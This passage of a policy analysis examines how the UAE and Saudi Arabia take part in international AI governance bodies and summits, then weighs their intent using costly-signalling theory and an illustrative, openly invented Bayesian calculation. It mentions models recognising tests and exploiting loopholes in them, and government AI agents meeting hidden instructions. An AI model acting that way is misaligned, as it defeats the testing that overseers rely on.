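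But the EU's ethics guidelines led to oversight only because European governments and legislators then passed a law. Saudi Arabia may be approaching a similar decision, since Alghamdi told the UNESCO forum that the kingdom was working on a comprehensive framework for AI. The framework will support Al-Oufaisan's case if it lets a public body test Humain's models and demand information from the company, but it will add little to what Saudi Arabia accepted in 2021 if it consists only of principles.

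Ethics work can also hinder safety work if a government cites its ethics centre when asked about safety. ICAIRE began work a few months before Britain announced its safety institute. Testing models was never ICAIRE's job, but the Saudi government has had time to give that job to someone.

### Reputation and human rights

Middle East AI News calls ICAIRE a "soft power play" that helps raise Saudi Arabia's international profile. The outlet does not present this as criticism, and people at the centre say similar things. Al-Oufaisan told Arab News that hosting the UNESCO forum affirmed the kingdom's "advanced standing" and international confidence in it.

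Some coverage claims far more than UNESCO granted. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* reports that UNESCO's vote selected Saudi Arabia "to lead the global AI ethics agenda". Category 2 status gives a centre a name, a logo and a place in a network, but no authority over other countries. The training can still be valuable even if a government funds it partly for prestige, since a woman in Sudan who learns to program gains just as much whatever the motive.

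The human rights objection is more serious. Saudi courts have imprisoned people for criticising the government on social media, and Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch have condemned such sentences for years. The Recommendation that ICAIRE promotes puts human rights first, so the kingdom gains credibility on the subject where critics think it deserves it least. The centre's staff may also be limited in what they can study. A researcher in Riyadh could safely write about bias in a hospital program, but might hesitate to investigate how the Saudi police use AI to watch people. ICAIRE's newsroom contains no study of Saudi surveillance.

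Saudi representatives emphasise the kingdom's cooperation with UNESCO. Al-Oufaisan notes that Saudi Arabia was among the first countries to adopt the Recommendation and among the first ten to complete the readiness assessment. Alghamdi told the forum that AI governance should be "inclusive, accountable and people centered". UNESCO's Regner called the partnership with Saudi Arabia "really meaningful" and said that every country needs a voice in governing AI. None of these remarks deals with the imprisonment of critics.

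UNESCO has a reasonable argument for working with the kingdom. Its rules call for a fair geographical spread of centres, and it would reach fewer people if it worked only with governments that respect free speech. Officials from countries that don't respect it may also need human rights training more than others. But this argument is stronger if the centre is free to examine its host. UNESCO's representative on the board could propose a study of facial recognition by Saudi public bodies, and the board's answer would show how much freedom ICAIRE has.

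## Seats on expert panels and in intergovernmental bodies

Besides their work with UNESCO, the UAE and Saudi Arabia take part in several expert panels and intergovernmental groups on AI. Both governments nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and both spoke at the first UN dialogue on governing AI in July 2026. Of the two, only Saudi Arabia belongs to GPAI, and only the UAE belongs to a Japanese-led group. Both governments gain information and contacts from these seats and have to do little in return. Only GPAI sets conditions for its members that outsiders can even partly check.

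| Body | How a seat is filled | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Duty at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, advisory panel | Government nominates one person | Yes | Yes | Share the findings |
| GPAI | Government adheres to the OECD's AI principles, and members admit it | No | Since February 2026 | Keep meeting the entry conditions and pay dues |
| Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group | Government joins voluntarily | Yes | No | None |
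| UN scientific panel | General Assembly appoints individuals | One national | No national | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to every UN member | Took part | Took part | None |

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what harm it might cause, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second edition concentrates on risks from frontier AI, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The New Delhi declaration, issued the same month, left these risks out.

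Each country invited to the Bletchley summit can nominate one person to the International AI Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) lists Fahad Albalawi of SDAIA for Saudi Arabia and Marwan Alserkal of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs for the UAE. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists the same two people. For the second edition, Saudi Arabia kept Albalawi and the UAE chose Noora AlMalek, an associate project manager in Al Olama's office, according to the July 2025 panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

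The 2026 edition lists the nominating countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but does not name their nominees. The United States had a nominee in July 2025 but is not on the list, which may be incomplete.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the first report. The panel meets at least twice and comments on drafts, but Bengio makes the final decision if members cannot agree. If Albalawi thought that a draft exaggerated the risk of biological weapons, for instance, he could say so at a meeting, and Bengio would look for wording that everyone accepted. If that failed, Albalawi could ask for his objection to appear in a footnote or appendix, but he could not remove the passage.

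The panel gave "technical feedback only" on the second edition, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments where they thought appropriate.

Saudi media have described the kingdom's role more generously. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that SDAIA took part for the second year running. The word "drafting" in the headline is misleading, because none of the more than 30 writers listed by Bengio and colleagues gives a Saudi or Emirati institution as an affiliation. The body of the article uses "preparing", which is fair, since reviewing a draft is part of preparing a report. The article also credits the report with proposing ways to strengthen safety standards, but the report makes no specific policy recommendations.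 However, the kingdom could have claimed a longer record, because Albalawi was already on the panel for the interim version.

The UAE, and probably Saudi Arabia, could also comment on the 2026 edition through industry reviewers. The UAE's G42 was one of 18, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The list also includes "HumAIn", which is probably the Saudi company Humain, although the entry gives no country.

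The only task the British list gives panel members in their own countries is to share and promote the report's findings. A news article or a seminar would be enough to fulfil it, and nobody asks governments whether they have changed a policy as a result.

A seat can still help a government learn. The report's secretariat staff work at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Emirati and Saudi officials have regular contact with a leading safety institute without belonging to the Network, and they see early what testers are finding. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. An Emirati or Saudi testing team that started today would face a harder job than Britain's did in 2023. Officials in both countries have had good reason to know this since at least February 2026.

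### GPAI and the OECD AI Principles

The G7 launched GPAI in 2020. In 2024, GPAI merged its work with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the combined partnership kept the GPAI name. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing its membership to 46 countries, according to the OECD.

A country that wants to join the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) must first adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which contains the OECD AI Principles. It must also show that it plays an active part in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", both at home and abroad. Members pay €20,000 a year and must keep meeting the conditions after they join, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Previously, under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a country that had not adhered to the Recommendation could endorse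 a separate list of principles instead.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* has five principles. AI should benefit people and the planet; respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; be transparent; be robust, secure and safe; and have people accountable for it. Five further recommendations concern national policy and international cooperation. The safety principle does not require governments to test models themselves, and a ministry could reasonably claim to support it by publishing guidance for companies.

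Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025, according to Okaz's *السعودية تعزز مكانتها في الذكاء الاصطناعي وتنضم إلى OECD* (2025). Saudi Gazette reported that it was then one of ten countries outside the OECD to have done so. By February 2026, it was a member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI).

SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, announced at the New Delhi summit that Saudi Arabia was the first Arab country to join GPAI. His claim fits the earlier membership, which consisted of the OECD countries, the EU, Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore before the two newcomers joined. But Saudi Arabia was not the first Arab country to adhere to the OECD's AI principles, since Egypt had done so by December 2023, according to the OECD's (2024) report to ministers.

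The human rights condition is the hardest to reconcile with Saudi Arabia's admission. The kingdom is an absolute monarchy that jails its critics, and the Recommendation asks for respect for democratic values. Membership is therefore poor evidence that a country respects human rights. A merger proposal from the OECD (2024) would have required all existing members to agree before a new one could join. If the members kept that rule, no democracy in the group blocked the Saudi application. The democracies may have judged that the kingdom would do more for responsible AI inside the group than outside it, or they may have looked mainly at its AI policies and paid less attention to its courts.

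The merger proposal puts GPAI and OECD countries "on an equal footing", with a council, a plenary, a steering group and an expert community. Saudi officials can therefore use their country's membership to help decide what the partnership works on, and they might also have a say in whether the UAE joins. Their nominee to Bengio's panel cannot help decide what the safety report covers.

The OECD's 2024 report to ministers assessed how governments were carrying out the Recommendation, but Saudi Arabia had not yet adhered, so the next such assessment will be the first that can cover the kingdom. A bad result would carry no penalty. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a legal guide to AI regulation, describes OECD recommendations as political commitments that governments are expected to try to implement. Outsiders can check whether Saudi Arabia has adhered and paid its dues, but whether it plays a "proactive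 role" is largely a matter of opinion.

### The claim of 60 policies

According to Zawya, Alghamdi also said in New Delhi that Saudi Arabia had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and ranked third in the world for contributions. Saudi Gazette reports that only the United States and Britain ranked higher.

The observatory keeps a database of AI policies from almost 70 countries so that governments can compare approaches and copy what works. Contributing entries is helpful, and SDAIA has evidently made the effort. But the number of entries measures how thoroughly a government reports, not how much it regulates. One Saudi entry describes ICAIRE, which does not regulate anyone. A country that lists every centre and course separately could easily outrank one that has passed a single strict law. A count of policies that let a public body test a model or demand information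 from a company would be far more relevant to safety oversight.

Saudi Arabia and the OECD launched a more promising project at a Riyadh conference, an Arabic-language observatory on responsible AI for the Middle East and North Africa. Alghamdi wants GPAI membership to extend AI risk monitoring to the region. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in Arabic, researchers who followed only English-language news might never hear of it. A public record of such cases, including any that involved Humain's models, would give a future regulator evidence to use.

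### The UAE and the Hiroshima Friends Group

The UAE is not a member of GPAI. The annual fee is trivial for the Emirati government, so cost cannot be the reason. The UAE may not have applied. It had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation by December 2023, and it is unclear whether it has since.

The UAE has joined a looser group with similar aims. In 2023, when Japan chaired the G7, the members began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In May 2024, Japan's government brought other countries that supported "the spirit" of the process into a Friends Group (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*). Arab News reported that the UAE was the group's only Arab member when it joined. The ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends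 Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) lists the UAE but not Saudi Arabia as of October 2025. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have therefore each been the first or only Arab country in a group that the other is not in.

Governments in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group meet, exchange information and hear from companies and researchers. Their plan for 2026 commits them to work "on a voluntary basis". The process checks whether developers follow its code of conduct, but only those that volunteer. The UAE's membership therefore creates no duty for G42 or the Technology Innovation Institute. The government could still ask both to file reports, and would not need a law to do so because it has close ties to them.

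### The UN advisory body and scientific panel

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary group of experts, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its members included Al Olama and Latifa al-Abdulkarim, a computer scientist who sat on Saudi Arabia's appointed Shura Council. In 2024 the group proposed a permanent scientific panel and a global dialogue among governments. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025.

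The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed a list after considering governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appointed everyone on it in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and no country may have more than two nationals on the panel. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the members' term runs until February 2029.

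The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Tuka Alhanai for the UAE. She leads research on machine learning at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus and is a founding partner of an AI services firm. The panel has no Saudi member, but most countries have none, so the absence is not evidence of the Saudi government's attitude. Alhanai's seat is a credit to her and to Abu Dhabi's universities, but it is not an Emirati government commitment, because she does not speak for the UAE and her membership places no obligations on it.

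Members of the UN panel have more influence over the text than the nominees to Bengio's advisory panel do, because the report is their own and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel covers only non-military AI and reports every year on benefits as well as risks, but it cannot set rules or recommend particular policies.

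The panel's independence has already drawn criticism. Several members work for companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Members must disclose their interests, and an article in Tech Policy Press argues that the panel should publish those interests for each member. The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, warned that AI was advancing faster than scientists could fully understand it or governments could regulate it, according to The National (2026).

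### What the two governments said in Geneva

A few days later, governments met in Geneva for the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is open to every UN member and has no power to regulate. Organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The UAE and Saudi Arabia also give priority to capacity-building.

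Al Olama, speaking for the UAE, said that AI must be open to "the many" to avoid becoming tyrannical, and that computing infrastructure should be spread around the world. He also called for an independent judiciary so that institutions like the UN could shape the technology's future. This idea is more ambitious than anything in the summit declarations, though The National's account gives no detail of how it would work.

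An Emirati account of the speech, Zawya's *On behalf of the UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, instead emphasizes Al Olama's request that governments regulate the technology less, govern its "impact and outcomes" more, and focus less on individual AI models.

There is a good case for regulating the uses and outcomes of AI rather than the models themselves. The same model can be harmless in a school and dangerous in a bank, and a country that mostly uses foreign models has more control over how people use them than over how developers build them. Rules about outcomes also go out of date more slowly than rules about a particular kind of model.

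But governing by outcomes works badly for the severe risks that the UAE recognised in Seoul, because it leans heavily towards waiting for proof. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a government needs to know before anyone tries, and it can only find out by testing the model. Bengio and colleagues describe this difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in useless rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed if they wait.

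Al Olama told the meeting that the UAE government would use AI agents in half of its operations within two years, which makes testing more urgent. An agent processing visas or payments could encounter hidden instructions like those in the Network's joint test. Testers would need to examine individual models and the software around them to check how it would respond.

Saudi Arabia sent its communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, along with Alghamdi. Alswaha argued that a few countries hold most of the advanced models and data centres and that the rest must not be left out. Okaz reports that he wanted access to AI to become a human right and promised language models that would serve the Arab and Islamic world. On the sidelines, SDAIA and ICAIRE held a session on safe and trusted AI with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia helped found. The organisation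 launched a guidebook on AI ethics for policymakers at the session, according to its *DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE Convene High-Level Session* (2026).

Saudi Arabia had been more specific about risk a few weeks earlier, when its UN ambassador, Abdulaziz Al-Wasel, addressed the scientific panel's co-chairs on behalf of the Arab Group, which includes the UAE. According to Okaz, he listed disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks as dangers of misuse and asked for accountability and respect for privacy. Okaz's account does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control over AI models.

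Al-Wasel also said that governments should play the central role in any future arrangements and that each had the right to set its own AI policy. Many governments would agree, and a state can hold this view while building strict oversight at home. But the view makes both Gulf states less likely to support a UN body with the power to inspect what they have built.

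## The UAE as partner of the 2027 summit and host in 2028

Hosting the 2028 AI summit will give the UAE more influence over international AI talks than any panel seat has. The UAE also has a role in the June 2027 summit in Geneva, although Swiss and Emirati accounts of this role differ. As of December 2026, few details of the role were public, and the UAE did not appear to have set a date, venue or theme for the 2028 summit.

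### Partner or co-chair

The two governments were planning the order of hosts before they announced it. On 28 January 2026 the Swiss cabinet, the Federal Council, confirmed that it wanted to host the 2027 summit and said the final decision would come at the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Six days later the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, met the UAE's president in Abu Dhabi. *UAE President, President of the Swiss Confederation discuss strengthening bilateral relations* (2026), a report on the meeting by the UAE's state news agency, WAM, already describes the summit as "set to be hosted" in Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028.

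Parmelin made the announcement in New Delhi on 19 February. He said he looked forward to working with the UAE "as partner for the Geneva summit", according to ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026). Two days later, WAM (2026) reported that the UAE would "co-chair" the summit and presented this as a sign of growing international trust in the country's approach. The Emirati outlet Al Jundi went further and called the summit "co-hosted".

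A co-chair would normally help run the meeting and negotiate its text, while a partner might only be consulted. Swiss documents fit the second role better. The Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) names two Swiss ministries as the organisers and mentions the UAE only because Parmelin met Abu Dhabi's crown prince. In August the Federal Council gave overall coordination to Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, and again described no Emirati role. In October Parmelin also called India a partner, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership*.

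Still, a second country can influence a summit if it has a goal of its own. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where ministers went further on severe risks than governments had at Bletchley. India co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted the next one, which is the path the UAE says it is on. But the Paris text suited both France and India, so it is hard to tell how much India shaped it.

### Preparations for Geneva

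The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings back the word "safe", after the New Delhi declaration left out "safety". However, it concerns how people use AI, and a government could pursue it without testing a frontier model.

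Swiss officials have added other aims. Parmelin wants to emphasise international law and commonly accepted rules, and he urged smaller nations to organise so that a few powers do not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that his colleague Albert Rösti wants "stable and effective processes" for international talks. Such processes could include progress reports, which the ministers at Seoul did not ask one another for.

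The preparatory meetings, called Road to Geneva, are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. At an early workshop in Zurich on 1 April, 40 participants discussed what the summit should deliver and which governments might oppose particular goals (ICT4Peace's *GenAI Zürich 2026, Zurich*, 2026). A conference near Lausanne in November covered countries' dependence on American and Chinese AI, a subject of obvious interest to the UAE (C4DT's *AI Sovereignty*). India helped organise an official event in Bengaluru on data sharing, computing and the energy use of data centres (the Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties, Trustworthy Technology Takes Centre Stage*, December). It is unclear whether the UAE has organised its own event, or whether the Swiss and Emirati governments have a joint working group.

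The lack of detail about 2028 is less significant. Switzerland announced its dates about 11 months ahead, so on the same schedule the UAE could wait until 2027 to announce its own.

### What a host controls

The AI summits have no charter or permanent secretariat, so each host makes most of the decisions that a standing organisation would make. One of the first is what to call the summit. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, and France changed the name to the AI Action Summit, signalling to ministries and companies that they could come to talk about investment. WAM calls the 2028 meeting the "Artificial Intelligence Summit", so the UAE can still add "safety" or leave it out.

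The host also sets the agenda. Britain focused the Bletchley summit on severe risks from frontier AI, while India chose access and development for New Delhi. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people at the New Delhi summit discussed child safety, national security and loss of control, but these subjects "didn't make it to the official outcome". *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that some policymakers said the shift from governance to commerce began at the Paris summit.

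The guest list affects what participants can agree on at a summit. Britain kept Bletchley small and on one subject, and by including China it made the declaration much more significant. Participants at France's far larger meeting found it harder to agree. In the UAE, the guest list would also determine how much criticism officials hear, because the country restricts protest and public criticism of its rulers. Organisations that have found fault with Emirati companies' safety policies would be useful guests.

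The host usually writes the first draft of the declaration. This is a considerable advantage when everyone has to agree, because a government that wants to add a paragraph on biological weapons, for example, must persuade all the others, and a single objection can keep it out. India's declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, appeared late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it.

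But a host cannot make countries sign, as France found when the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi, the White House's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged countries to build on American technology. An Emirati draft calling for strong international testing would probably meet the same opposition, and the UAE needs American approval for its chips.

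Side agreements are easier, because only those who want to join have to agree. South Korea used its summit to obtain safety promises from AI companies. India obtained two voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, in which companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. France used side agreements for investment and for a platform to fund public-interest AI.

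The UAE could build on India's language promise by asking companies to publish Arabic safety tests of their models. It could also ask the future tenants of Stargate UAE to let a public body test their models. It could make both requests without the approval of the other governments at the summit.

### What the UAE says it wants

WAM's February announcement lists the UAE's aims as inclusive growth, knowledge transfer, help for developing countries and frameworks for global cooperation. Al Olama describes the country's role as "building bridges" between nations. The announcement also promises safe AI, responsible regulation and global standards for trustworthy use. It does not mention severe risks, evaluations or a safety institute.

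These aims are consistent with what the UAE has said elsewhere. Safety is one of six principles in the position on international AI policy that its cabinet approved in 2024. The others include progress, cooperation and sustainability. At the UN dialogue in July 2026, Al Olama asked governments to focus more on the outcomes of AI and less on individual models. An Emirati summit based on these views would probably discuss who has access to AI and how people use it, and spend less time on what the most capable models can do.

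The UAE's conduct at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, held in Barbados in November 2026 outside the main series, supports the same conclusion. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Emirati minister of state spoke about languages, education and protecting heritage sites. She also presented the Falcon models, including a new one for the Emirati dialect. Their developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, had missed the deadline for its safety framework, and the summit would have been a good occasion to announce one. However, Al Kaabi's roundtable was called "AI for Humanity", so culture was a natural subject, and a short official report may leave out what the delegation said in other sessions.

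Al Olama came closer to the safety argument in October, when he said that AI should earn trust through risk-based oversight and accountability before it gains broader powers to make decisions, according to Ibrahim's *Omar Al Olama*. The principle applies to his government's plans for AI agents. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi to showcase 100+ live government AI uses at global summit* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi alone already has more than 100 uses of AI in its public services. Before 2028 the UAE could test some of these systems against hidden instructions and publish the failures. Few other hosts could present such evidence from their own administration, and the UAE would need no one else's consent to do so.

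The UAE is also discussing AI security with the United States and its partners in the Pax Silica supply-chain group. In June 2026 it joined 35 countries in a statement on the opportunities of AI, according to WAM's *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). In November the group discussed five possible working groups, including one on "pro-innovation" policy and another on the security of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Emirati delegate, Omran Sharaf, talked with the president of the security company CrowdStrike about protecting such models (WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026)). Protecting a model from theft is valuable, but it does not establish whether the model itself is dangerous. Sharaf had also attended the foreign minister's February meeting with Parmelin about the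 two summits (WAM's *Abdullah bin Zayed meets Swiss Confederation President* (2026)), so he could bring this work to the summit.

### Whether hosting leads to a safety institute

Optimists can point out that all four hosts so far have announced a safety institute, three of them within months of their own summit.

| Host | Summit | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Announced a week before the summit |
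| South Korea | May 2024 | Opened six months after the summit |
| France | February 2025 | Announced less than two weeks before the summit |
| India | February 2026 | Announced a year before the summit |
| Switzerland | June 2027 | None in the government's main summit announcements |
| UAE | 2028 | None announced with its hosting role |

A summit gives officials a deadline and an audience. A minister who opens a meeting on AI wants something to announce, and an institute costs little compared with the investments that leaders usually present.

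This pattern probably overstates the effect of hosting. Governments volunteer to host, and those that already care about AI safety may be more likely both to host a summit and to found an institute. Britain had a frontier AI taskforce months before the Bletchley summit, and its institute grew out of that team. Japan, Singapore and Canada founded institutes without hosting a summit. South Korea and France had also endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent, which the UAE had not.

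India is a better comparison for the UAE because it had not endorsed the Statement of Intent either. Its government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025, less than two weeks before India co-chaired the Paris summit, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi offered to host the next one. Hosting in 2026 therefore cannot have been the only reason for the institute, although the prospect of a leading role in the summits may have contributed to the decision. If the UAE followed India's timing, it would announce an institute shortly before Geneva, in the first half of 2027.

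India's example is less encouraging about what happens after a government creates an institute. The Indian institute relies on a group of universities and other partners instead of one central laboratory, which is a sensible way to start but makes it harder to see who is responsible for testing a particular model. A year after announcing the institute, India hosted a summit whose declaration named no severe risk, and the country still does not belong to the Network. Hosting may well encourage a government to create an institute, but the institute does not necessarily influence the summit or produce evaluations that others can use.

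### Whether hosting rewards promotion

India had good reasons to be pleased with its summit. Its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, although the largest pledges on Nolan's list run longer, Reliance's for seven years and Adani's until 2035. Some participants thought the event resembled a trade fair. A future host could conclude that leaving out difficult safety questions has few drawbacks and attracts more signatures and money.

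The UAE has stronger commercial interests in AI than most hosts, and it has experience hosting AI events. In October 2026 Abu Dhabi held the Ai Everything expo, which the organisers promoted under the slogan "The New Intelligence Order from Abu Dhabi", promising more than 400 companies and 200 investors. Safety was a prominent concern around the event, according to The National's *AI safety and rapid rise of advanced technology key topics* (2026), but the organisers emphasised working products and financial returns. There is a risk that the 2028 summit will too closely resemble a trade show, which is not meant for negotiating safety rules.

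Sponsors of the Geneva summit may not influence its direction, agenda or political outcomes, according to the Swiss government's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The main event is expected to cost about 6 million francs. The UAE could adopt the same rule, but it would only partly solve the problem there. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, so the company could influence the government without sponsoring anything.

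The UAE's record as host of COP28, the 2023 UN climate conference, is a reason not to assume that its commercial interests will weaken the AI summit. Critics objected that the conference's president, Sultan Al Jaber, also ran Abu Dhabi's national oil company. Yet the conference produced the first COP agreement to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. A host with a commercial interest may want to prove its critics wrong, and may be able to persuade other governments with the same interest to agree.

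But COP28 took place under a climate treaty with a permanent UN secretariat, and dozens of governments had pressed for stronger language for years. The AI summits have no treaty or secretariat, and the governments that wrote about severe risks in Seoul accepted a declaration in New Delhi that left those risks out. Some of those governments would have to press the UAE for more, and Geneva is their best chance to start. If they agreed there to report on what they had done about the Seoul undertakings, the UAE would have to decide whether to put those reports on the 2028 agenda.

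## What the record says about intent

Emirati and Saudi officials often say they want AI to be safe. Officials who only wanted good publicity would say much the same, so these statements are poor evidence of what either government plans to build. Their actions are better evidence, especially those that required them to give something up.

### How actions reveal intent

People who study war and diplomacy have long faced this problem. A leader who promises to defend an ally may be bluffing, and the ally has no direct way to find out. Game theorists call a promise "cheap talk" if the leader gives up nothing to make it. A "costly signal" is an act that reveals intent because a government without that intent would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires.

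Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways leaders can signal their intentions. They sink costs when they spend something at the start, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they ensure they will suffer later if they break their word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. In his mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He notes that real crises do not always follow this logic. Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the distinction to organisations that states join, which may hold a state to a commitment or give it a costly way to show what it wants.

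Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs are paid over time, like the yearly budget of a research centre. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but a state recovers some of their value if it follows through. A laboratory for testing AI models is a fair example, since a government that never intends to use it would be wasting its money. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when they were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

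The wealth and political systems of the two Gulf states affect how well these ideas apply to them. Both are rich, so their spending reveals less about their priorities than Kenya's would, but it reveals more when they don't fund something as cheap as a safety institute. The more serious drawback of an institute would be political, because it might publish bad news about G42 or Humain.

In Fearon's idea of tying hands, a public promise binds leaders because people at home can punish them for breaking it. Emirati and Saudi citizens cannot vote out their rulers, so a public promise to them binds those rulers less than it would bind a leader in France or India. Foreigners can sometimes punish a broken promise instead. American officials who can block chip shipments, for example, have more influence over Abu Dhabi's AI policy than most Emiratis do.

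### What each kind of act costs

| Act | Main cost | How far it binds | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a summit declaration | Almost none | No enforcement | Four signed | Three signed |
| Joining an intergovernmental group | Staff time; €20,000 a year for GPAI | Loose conditions at most | Hiroshima Friends Group | GPAI |
| Funding a centre | Running costs every year | Weakly, since the host can withdraw | No equivalent of ICAIRE reported | ICAIRE |
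| Hosting a summit | Several million dollars and public scrutiny | Sets a date, but no required result | 2028 | None in this series |
| Admitting outside testers | Loss of control over bad news | Strongly, once results are public | None reported by the state | None reported |
| Passing a law on frontier models | New duties for state-owned companies | Most strongly, if an independent body enforces it | None known | None known; a general AI framework is in preparation |

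Both governments have taken several of the easy steps but, as far as the public record shows, neither of the two hardest. Saudi Arabia spends real money on ICAIRE, but that money goes to training and ethics work. The spending shows that the kingdom is willing to fund those activities, but it is little evidence of whether it would pay for model testing.

Hosting a summit is middling evidence of a commitment to AI safety. The UAE will receive foreign delegations and journalists in 2028, and having no safety institute by then may be embarrassing. But a government that only wanted attention would also like to host, so the offer does not clearly distinguish the two motives.

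Admitting outside testers may be a stronger signal of intent than passing a law. In an absolute monarchy, a ruler can change a law by decree or tell officials not to enforce it, but can't withdraw a foreign institute's finding that a state-owned company's model helps people make weapons. G42's published framework provides only limited outside scrutiny, because the company still largely checks itself.

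### How unusual it is to be outside the Network

The two states' absence from the Network looks less bad when compared with that of other countries. Ministers from 27 countries endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement in May 2024, but 18 of those countries were not among the Network's founding members six months later.

Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, four of the 18, take part through the EU's seat. The other 14 have no seat of any kind: Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the UAE. They make up 61% of the 23 signatories that remain without the four EU members. Some of them, such as Switzerland and New Zealand, have strong universities and well-run governments, and it would be odd to conclude from their absence that they do not care about AI safety.

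Even 61% understates how common it was to be outside the network. Eight of the nine founding countries had already endorsed the Statement of Intent. Of the 15 non-EU countries that had endorsed only the ministers' text, all but Kenya stayed outside. The UAE belonged to this group, and that alone was reason to expect its absence.

### A calculation with invented numbers

How much a signature or an absence should count as evidence of intent depends on how much more or less common it is among governments that are serious about AI safety than among those that are not. This follows from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. If both groups sign equally often, a signature should not change our view of a government's intent.

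Suppose there are 1,000 governments in a position like that of the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and 300 of them are serious, meaning that they intend to build safety oversight within a few years. Before seeing any evidence, the chance that a particular government is serious is 30%. These numbers are made up, and readers can replace them with their own.

A summit declaration is easy to sign, so suppose that 95% of the serious governments and 85% of the others sign it. With 285 serious signatories and 595 others, the chance that a signatory is serious is 32%, only two points above the initial 30%.

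Now suppose that 80% of the serious governments are absent from the Network, mostly because nobody invited them, and 95% of the others are absent. There are then 240 serious absentees and 665 others, so the chance that an absent government is serious is 27%. For a government that has both signed and stayed outside, the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel out:

| Evidence | If serious | If not serious | Chance of being serious, starting from 30% |
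|---|---|---|---|
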